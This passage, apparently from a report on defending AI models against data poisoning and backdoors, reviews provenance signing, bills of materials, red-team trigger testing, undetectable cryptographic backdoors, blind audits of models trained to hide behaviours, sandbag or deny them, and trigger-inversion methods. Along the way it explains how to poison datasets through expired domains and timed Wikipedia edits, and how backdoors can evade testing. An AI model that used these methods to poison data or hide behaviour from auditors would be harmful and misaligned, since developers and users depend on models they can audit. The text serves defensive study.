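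The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the most detailed advice. They advise organizations to hash data in storage and in transit, sign the original version of each dataset, and have whoever revises it sign the revision. The records should go into an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't quietly alter old ones. Whenever developers access the database for a training run, they should verify its certificate and abort the run if the check fails. The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data.

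This advice is much more specific than the advice on filtering. An engineer could start building most of it from the agencies' text alone.

### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A user who knows the correct hash can therefore download the file from anywhere and check it against that hash. The hash has to come from a place the attacker doesn't control, since if an attacker replaces both the file and the published hash, the new file will pass the check.

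A digital signature ties the hash to a key:

1. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. The signer computes the hash H(m) of the file m and uses the private key to turn it into a signature s.
3. A user receives a file m′ together with s, computes H(m′), and runs a verification procedure on H(m′), s and the public key.
4. Verification succeeds only if m′ is identical to m and the signer used the matching private key.

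A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. Linking the key to a person or company takes further evidence, such as a certificate. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, links keys to existing accounts. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, a publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the system records the signature in a public log. The log records who signed the file but not which site distributed it. Anyone who takes over the publisher's account can also produce valid signatures.

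Hashes and signatures contain no information about what a model learned, so a backdoored model can be signed in the same way as a clean one. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to pictures and other media. They quote earlier guidance that this metadata alone doesn't show whether the content is true.

### Split-view poisoning and frontrunning

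Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this.

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves, perhaps years later. Whoever controls an address by then decides what the user gets. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different data. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the index, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

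Attackers can take control of web addresses by buying their domain names after they expire. Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains hosted between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images in the datasets they measured, and older datasets generally had a larger share. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% across datasets in a table of 2023 results, but from 0.02% to 0.79% in the text. New datasets were also vulnerable. An attacker could have controlled 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

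The researchers bought six expired domains for each of these datasets and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded them. They served no images, but they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for earlier attacks on two datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions 3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

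Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on a model using their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model assign the attacker's label to a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted particular pictures, so they don't show that 1,000 images would plant a backdoor with a reusable trigger. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning rates as low as 0.001% were enough for some attacks, including backdoors, and an attacker with $60 could control ten times that share.

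The other method, frontrunning, suits datasets that take regular snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Volunteers often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in the snapshot for good. English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would copy a given article:

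predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of that snapshot)

If the last snapshot reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes after starting, and the next one starts at midnight, the attacker should expect it to reach the article at about 5:10 a.m. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could expect to predict the time to within an hour, allowing another 30 minutes for uncertainty about when the earlier copies were made. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

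From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They based the estimates on edit histories and made no edits. They say that limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep an attacker well below these levels. The agencies repeat the 6.5% figure without this caveat and say that the analysis "demonstrated" it. Still, a real attacker would need to poison only a small fraction of that share.

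### Which fix stops which attack

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the maintainer computes them before the attack. Suppose a 2021 index lists the address of a photograph on a hobbyist's website, along with its caption, "speed limit sign", and its hash. The domain expires, and an attacker buys it and puts a picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker at the same address. A developer who downloads the picture in 2024 finds that its hash doesn't match the index and discards it. The developer can do this without knowing what the trigger looks like.

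A strict hash check would also discard a photograph that had only been resized. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though Carlini and colleagues found no sign of an attack on this dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep many of them. But attackers can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so the researchers don't consider perceptual hashes a meaningful defense.

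Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the official snapshot when someone computes its hash. The remedy is to make the attacker control the page for longer. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Given an average detection time of 2.5 hours for vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from an edit made at a random time, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring it. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a period and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%. An attacker could still choose neglected articles or make subtle edits that moderators don't recognize as malicious.

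Neither remedy works if a page is already poisoned when it is first crawled and stays that way. An attacker who publishes 250 poisoned documents (the number that was enough in the 2025 language-model study) on a personal website doesn't need to buy expired domains or time any edits. The agencies acknowledge that ordinary web crawls have no trusted original version to hash.

Some maintainers have acted on the findings. In the revised version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets (Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, and four from LAION) now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images. They also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the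 paper reports no change to the snapshots.

People may not check hashes even when they are published. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one script per dataset checked them, and PubFig's required users to run the check separately. The agencies' advice to publish hashes and verify them during download is therefore well supported for this one attack, as long as the developer can do without the images that have changed harmlessly.

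### When every check passes

Suppose a developer buys 10,000 customer-service conversations to fine-tune a model. An employee of the supplier has written 250 of them so that the model will reveal account details whenever a message contains a certain order number. The supplier signs the dataset without knowing this.

The developer verifies the supplier's signature and records the delivery in an append-only ledger. Before training, the developer checks the ledger's certificate, as the agencies advise. After training, it signs the model and publishes a bill of materials that correctly lists the dataset. A customer downloads the model and verifies all of it again.

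Every check correctly passes, because the data is what the supplier delivered and the model is what the developer trained, but the backdoor is still there. A certificate from the supplier wouldn't have helped, because the agencies ask only about *known* compromised data. Version control would have shown changes made after delivery, but these examples were already poisoned when they arrived.

A developer who deliberately plants a backdoor can pass the same checks. Signatures and provenance records detect neither attack, so a security team shouldn't count a valid signature as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

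### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

Signing helps users who trust a developer confirm that they have that developer's model. In 2023, Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face. That model couldn't have carried a valid signature from the original developer, so users who required one would have rejected it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it handles models of any format and size, and works with Sigstore, self-signed certificates or ordinary key pairs. Google (2025), which helped launch it, says the purpose is to let users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developers created. Signing can do this, but it does not guarantee how the model will behave.

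NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF says it has also integrated its signing format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, and has experimented with Kaggle on ways to make signing easier.

More people may be signing models than verifying the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, reports that producers are adopting signing but that enforcement during download "remains manual". An add-on can verify a model automatically, but only if an operator has installed it and labeled the workloads it should cover. API customers can't verify the model, because they never receive the file.

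*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. A signed commit shows who changed a repository, whereas model signing applies to the finished model. The count also predates the OpenSSF software. There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to tell how far model signing has spread beyond a few large catalogs.

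A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. Templates and configuration files are often unsigned, so an attacker can change them after the release is signed. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper says this is rare on open model hubs. Converted models cause a related problem. Many users run a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, and since rounding changes the file, the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy has to sign it, and users then have to trust that person too.

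### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components, which companies use to check whether they are running anything with a known flaw. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing standards don't fully capture AI systems, because datasets and models raise extra questions about provenance and compliance. Both formats now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes their adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing standards and the manual work of keeping the lists up to date.

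The largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), measured how complete AI bills of materials would be, not how many developers publish them. The researchers started with about 2.9 million public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each model from whatever its page and files disclose, and did not fill in missing information.

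All of the AI bills of materials had the required fields, which cover basic structure and identification, but many lacked useful information about the model, such as its limitations and safety risks. Erfan and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that documentation for models on Hugging Face says little about training datasets, the information that matters most for tracing poisoned data. A company could satisfy a contract that requires "an AI bill of materials" with a valid file that names no training data.

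*AIBoMGen*, by Erfan and colleagues, describes a tool that creates the list during training and signs it, recording the datasets, the training environment and the hashes of the files. This approach is better because it leaves less room for a developer to forget or misstate what went into the model. It doesn't solve the problem of the poisoned conversations, which would appear in the list under their correct hash.

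### Limiting who can poison, and recalling models

These measures can be useful even if they don't detect backdoors. MITRE recommends bills of materials partly because they allow a rapid response to reported vulnerabilities, and the agencies say provenance tracking helps identify the source of malicious data.

Access controls reduce the number of people who can plant a backdoor. If an organization cuts the number of employees who can edit its training data from 400 to 12, an attacker has fewer people to bribe and fewer accounts to steal. Signed revisions may also deter insiders, since the ledger links each change to the key of the person who made it. These ordinary security arguments are probably right, but MITRE cites no tests for its entries on access, and OWASP gives no evidence that vetting vendors prevents poisoning. Access controls also can't limit who writes the web pages that a developer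 crawls.

MITRE's advice to identify users of a production model helps less because it only limits who can send the model a trigger directly. An attacker can still hide the trigger in an email or web page that an authorized user gives to the model.

The argument that records help with recalling models is stronger. Suppose a company has trained 40 models and learns that one supplier's data was poisoned. With complete records, it can find and withdraw the six models trained on that data instead of having to suspect all 40. Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, proposes combining signatures, model descriptions and bills of materials so that anyone could run this kind of search, even before a model goes into use. He presents this as a goal that OpenSSF and others are working toward.

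Provenance records can also narrow the search for poisoned examples. If investigators use them to trace the problem to one delivery of 20,000 documents, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 200, which one person can read in an afternoon.

Provenance records can help identify which models were trained on poisoned data only after someone has discovered the poison by other means. The records also have to be detailed enough to narrow the search. If the poison came from one website, a source recorded only as "web crawl" won't help, because it will match a great many models. Companies that fine-tune a base model need its developer's records as well as their own.

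After finding the affected models, the company still has to repair them. If it fine-tuned a model on a small dataset and kept an earlier, clean version of the data, it can retrain cheaply. The developer of a large base model may have to choose between repeating a very expensive training run and trying to remove the backdoor from the existing model.

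## Red-team testing for unknown triggers

Someone who receives a finished model may have no training data to filter or records to check, but can still run the model and see what it does. API customers can do this too, so more people can use testing than filtering or signature checks.

### What the documents ask for

MITRE's ATLAS entry "Validate AI Model" tells defenders to check that a model behaves as it should, which includes "testing for backdoor triggers" and looking for possible data leaks and signs of adversarial influence. It assigns this work to the evaluation stage and to later monitoring and maintenance. The entry doesn't specify any tests or explain how testers should choose inputs if they don't know the trigger.

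The eighth measure in OWASP's Top 10 entry is "Test model robustness with red team campaigns and adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". Federated learning is a puzzling example because it trains one model on data held by several parties and doesn't test anything. OWASP also advises developers to compare a model's outputs with trusted sources for signs of poisoning, but that can reveal a backdoor only if somebody happens to trigger it during the comparison.

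The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comprehensive security testing and adversarial testing before deployment. "When appropriate and possible", they also recommend formal verification, or mathematically proving that a system has some property. They want organizations to repeat this work whenever new data or user feedback goes into the model. Thorough testing can identify security flaws, as they write, but they don't discuss flaws that appear only on inputs nobody thinks to try.

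A tester who knows the trigger can enter it and see what happens. Without it, the tester has to guess, or find some way to make the model give it away. (Programs that compute a likely trigger from the weights are a different method, and API customers can't use the ones that need weights.)

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Attackers want a backdoored model to stay accurate when the trigger is absent, since a model that fails its tests won't reach users. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user's suggestion. The model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same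 as before, but when the phrase comes first, it agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion. Testers could ask it about every capital without discovering the phrase.

The same problem affects customers who test a model on their own data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on customer records it kept back and finds that it is as accurate as the company promised. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's test misses the backdoor because a random sample of records is very unlikely to contain the right combination of digits.

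It's possible to calculate how much a clean test result proves. Let p be the share of inputs on which the model misbehaves, and suppose that testers draw n inputs at random and see no failures. If p were the true rate, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

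For 10,000 tests, the limit p is about 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests.

A limit on the failure rate estimated from testing applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million ordinary prompts, 10,000 such prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including it. The testers can then truthfully report a failure rate below 0.03%, while the attacker can still make the model fail almost every time by including the trigger. Testing more ordinary prompts helps very little, because the attacker chose a rare trigger.

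Testers could try unusual inputs instead, but there are too many to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at 1,000 prompts per second. The actual search may be easier, since many triggers tolerate some variation and an attacker may prefer real words. A list of 20,000 words has only 400 million ordered pairs, which a tester could try in about five days at the same speed. But that search would miss a three-word phrase, a writing style or a trigger that depends on the topic of the conversation.

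The tester also has to recognize the bad behavior. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one output in 1,000, the search through 400 million pairs will produce about 400,000 false alarms.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor better than by choosing a rare trigger. Their first result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures depend on them, so a security team that trusts signed files already relies on this assumption.

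1. The attacker creates a pair of keys for digital signatures and keeps the private key secret.
2. The attacker adds a component to an ordinary classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, so the classifier gives its usual answer.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part. The component then replaces the classifier's answer with the one the attacker wants.

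In the bank's case, the signature could go into the low-order digits of the application. A tester would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this property black-box undetectability. A tester who can send inputs and see the answers, and who has a realistic amount of computing time, can't tell the backdoored classifier from the honestly trained one or find even one input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Someone who could read the weights still couldn't produce a trigger, but might notice the signature checker, because it isn't hidden in this construction.

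Another construction hides the backdoor even from people with the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can distinguish the result from a clean network. That rules out spectral signatures. It also limits the formal verification that the six agencies recommend, because no efficient procedure could approve the clean networks and reject the backdoored ones.

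Anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out this construction's key and trigger the backdoor on any other input. Training also adjusts all the weights in most practical networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting values would survive that. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the model or the training run can build an undetectable backdoor. They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, and that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk. This conclusion holds if it means that no test can detect every backdoor, but the proof doesn't cover backdoors made by ordinary poisoning. Someone who slips 250 documents into a training set can't install a cryptographic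 signature checker, and has to accept whatever the model learns from the documents.

Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning probably fail their stricter standard, because there is evidence that spectral signatures can find them. This helps a defender with access to activations, but not an API customer. Someone who can only send prompts can miss a trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:" even if the backdoor uses no cryptography.

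### When a defender can work out the trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies which backdoors a defender could stop in principle. It models the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a backdoored function and the defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper finds that if computing time is unlimited, defending is exactly as hard as learning functions of that kind from examples. With realistic limits on computing time, defending is easier than learning, but it is impossible for functions complex enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that people who have its code still can't work out its secrets.

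The attacker in that game chooses the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples labelled according to V. If the attack succeeds, the model shows the backdoor behavior when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, even on inputs that weren't in S. The training procedure has therefore learned V from examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too, so the attacker can't install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

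Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. Under the first rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models responded correctly to 86% to 94% of new sequences, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The second rule mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, and both sides did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, and the defender was about as accurate as the attacker on each.

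Kaneko's result is hard for a red team to use because it assumes the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply these examples, and suggests they could come from red-teaming or an incident investigation. The result is therefore more useful after an attack, when a company may have logs of triggered prompts and wants to know what else sets off the backdoor. The company might need many logs, since the guarantee requires as many examples as the attacker used. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or specially design the training inputs. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

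### Blind audits of models with planted behavior

Researchers have also tested auditors by training a model to have a hidden behavior, then asking people or AI agents to discover it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The results were worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the hidden behavior was deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

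Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat because a team can't take part again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as constant flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, while others depended on the situation, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit their behavior when asked.

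In every run, the agent could chat with the model and write its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and in some runs it had one more tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. There were 16 runs for each model and set of tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
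| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three other ways to prompt the model, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same three, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three other ways to prompt the model were writing the first words of its answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a text with no chat format. They helped only when a second model produced the prompts in bulk. When the agent had to write the text-completion prompts itself, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

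Tools could also make the agent worse. The honesty tool often led models to produce false confessions of misbehavior, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Access to the model's internals helped with some of the easier models but didn't match the best prompting tools.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. It succeeded on 51.3% of runs, averaged across the tools, with the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded on only 22.2% with models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and had the stronger training, a combination that a real attacker could choose. No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points for these harder models.

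The result most relevant to backdoors comes from models that flattered only Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it had the models write user messages in bulk, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the models treated people from other companies. It found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker training against confessing. A model can therefore reveal the condition for its hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know what to ask. The same method might expose a trigger phrase, but AuditBench provides no evidence of this because none of its 14 behaviors depended on an arbitrary phrase.

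A planted objective tends to influence many related conversations, so an auditor who asks about roughly the right subject may see signs of it. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger can leave every conversation without the trigger unchanged, so the success rates in AuditBench are probably too optimistic for such backdoors, though a more capable agent might do better than Haiku 4.5. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behavior. In practice, auditors have to decide whether a model has one at all, and they can't learn that from an agent that always makes ten guesses.

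Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested something closer to a backdoor. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views favoring that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

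Auditors then received different amounts of information and tried five prompting methods, with 30 responses for each combination of method, model and level of information. The methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or knew what kind of user set off the behavior but not which politician it favored. A single result of zero out of 30 is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as about 10%, but at both of these levels the result was zero for every method and every trained model. When the auditor knew the politician, the highest success rate was 17%, from directly questioning the medium-sized model.

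Even when Petri's instructions included both the politician and the condition, the results were inconclusive. The trained models showed the behavior in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training. Without a clean version of that model for comparison, auditors could easily have concluded wrongly that it had been trained to be loyal.

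Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every combination of plausible condition and plausible beneficiary, but say that the number of conversations quickly becomes prohibitive. Testing 50 conditions and 100 politicians, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. The auditors would also need to think of the right condition and the right politician to include.

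### What a red team can establish

Red teams can test for known triggers easily and reliably. If another company reports that a phrase activates a backdoor in a popular base model, anyone using that model can try the phrase the same day. A team that has tried to remove the backdoor can use the same test to see whether the trigger still works.

Testers can also try conditions that an attacker would plausibly choose. Attackers want a trigger that will occur at the right time, which narrows the options. Obvious candidates are dates, names of organizations, the language of the prompt, and signs that the model is deployed rather than being tested. The year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* would be easy to check for. A tester could give the model the same 200 programming tasks with each year from 2023 to 2035, which requires only 2,600 outputs. If the share of outputs with security flaws jumps from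 5% for one year to 40% for the next, the tester has found something worth investigating without guessing the exact behavior.

Such tests need few prompts per condition if the behavior is easy to recognize. With an attack success rate of 70%, the chance that five triggered prompts all fail to produce the behavior is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, assuming the prompts are independent. A team could therefore check 1,000 conditions with 5,000 prompts. Combinations are much harder to test, because 1,000 conditions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. An attacker can therefore evade the test by requiring several conditions at once, such as a particular customer name, a particular month and a request for code.

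Red-team tests cannot establish that a model has no backdoor, however many are run. MITRE's recommendation is sound if it means testing for known triggers and a list of plausible conditions, but aspirational if it means finding any trigger an attacker might have chosen. A company that buys a red-team assessment should ask for the list of conditions tested, the number of prompts for each, and the behavior the testers checked for. Without these details, the buyer cannot tell which triggers the testers ruled out.

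## Reconstructing triggers from a finished model

A red team that knows nothing about the trigger has to guess it, but someone who has the model's weights can try to calculate it by searching for an input pattern that changes the model's behavior the way a trigger would. Researchers call this trigger inversion. It suits people who download finished models because it doesn't require the training data or the supplier's records.

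### What the documents ask for

Trigger inversion could supply the triggers for the tests that MITRE recommends, but MITRE doesn't name it. OWASP's Top 10 entry and the six agencies' joint sheet don't name it either, and recommend only adversarial testing. NIST's AI 100-2 describes trigger reconstruction as a way to mitigate backdoors, but it is a research survey and doesn't explain how to run a scan. A security team following MITRE's advice therefore has to choose a method from the research literature.

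### Neural Cleanse

The best-known method for image classifiers is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). *Neural Cleanse* gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. It should take large changes to make a clean model identify every face as Bill Gates, but adding the small symbol is enough in the backdoored model. A defender who knows neither the symbol nor the target can compute, for each person the model recognizes, the smallest change that makes it identify every face as that person, and then check whether one of these changes is unusually small.

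A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the original pixel to replace. The pattern Δ gives the replacement colors. Applying them to a picture x produces

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each possible target class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimize

Σₓ ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model, and the sum runs over a set of clean pictures. The classification loss ℓ is low when the model assigns the altered picture to class t. The mask size |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. A larger λ favors smaller masks, and the program adjusts λ so that the trigger still works on nearly all the pictures.

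The defender repeats this for every class and then looks for an outlier among the mask sizes. Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data is normally distributed. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

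Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes of 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 30. The median is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5, so the denominator is about 3.7. The last class has an index of 69.5 / 3.7, or about 19. The next highest index is 1.5, for the class with a mask size of 105. If the defender used the average and the standard deviation instead, the last class would score only about 3, because its small mask inflates the standard deviation.

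In the original tests on digits, traffic signs and faces, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean model had one below 2. These results are mainly of historical interest because attackers have since developed many triggers that don't fit the method's assumptions.

### Triggers without a small mask

Neural Cleanse relies on the real trigger changing fewer pixels than any other pattern that would redirect every picture to one class. An attacker can break this assumption by blending a faint pattern into the whole picture. If the picture has 32 × 32 pixels and the pattern replaces 20% of each pixel's value, the mask size is about 205. This is twice the size for the clean classes in the example, so a search for small masks would not favor it.

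No single mask and pattern can reproduce a trigger that differs from picture to picture. Triggers can also be changes of style, such as giving a photograph the colors of a sunset. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that existing methods fail on these triggers because they look for a fixed pattern of pixels. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe attacks that make a model misclassify only one or a few particular pictures. These attacks plant no trigger, so there is nothing to reconstruct.

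If an attacker backdoors six of the ten classes, the outlier test fails because the median mask size will be small and the four clean classes will be the outliers. The test also can't work with two classes, because both mask sizes are equally far from the median and each gets an index of 0.67, whatever the sizes are. Many text classifiers have only two classes, such as positive and negative for reviews.

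False alarms are possible too, since some triggers also work on clean models.

### Picking the wrong target in CLIP models

OpenAI's CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions and can classify pictures without being trained on a fixed set of classes. InverTune, a defense for such models, estimates the attacker's target, reconstructs a trigger for it and then adjusts the model to remove the backdoor. To estimate the target, it optimizes a patch, pastes it into many pictures and checks which class the model chooses most often.

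Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested whether InverTune can identify a backdoor's target when the trigger isn't a patch. They started with a CLIP model backdoored to classify pictures containing a small patch as "banana". InverTune identified the target correctly, with 76% of the test pictures classified as bananas. They then replaced the patch with a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and kept the same target. InverTune wrongly chose "screen", which accounted for 73% of the classifications.

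Because of this mistake, the repair failed, lowering the new backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) only from 93.8% to 72.6%. When the researchers gave InverTune the target, "banana", and changed nothing else, the ASR fell to 3.5%. Clean accuracy was 54.6% in both cases, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy couldn't have told the failed repair from the successful one.

InverTune similarly misidentified the target of BadVision, a published attack that also spreads its trigger over the whole picture. It chose "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the backdoor still worked 55.7% of the time after the repair. Wang, Cai and colleagues were developing a competing defense, so they had an interest in finding such failures. But supplying the correct target and changing nothing else is a convincing way to isolate the cause.

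They also showed that a defender may not need to know the trigger's exact shape. Using 256 clean pictures and no information about the trigger or target, they optimized faint noise over the whole picture and, separately, a patch in the center to change the model's internal representation as much as possible. On BadVision, the noise raised the average probability of the target class by 30.6 percentage points and the patch by 0.03. On BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch in the corner, the optimized patch raised it by 3.4 points and the noise by 0.1. The optimized patch had four times the area of the trigger and was in a different place, yet the target's probability rose more than that of any other class. A defender can therefore try both kinds of change, though this experiment doesn't show that either would reveal a trigger based on style or meaning.

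### Why text is harder

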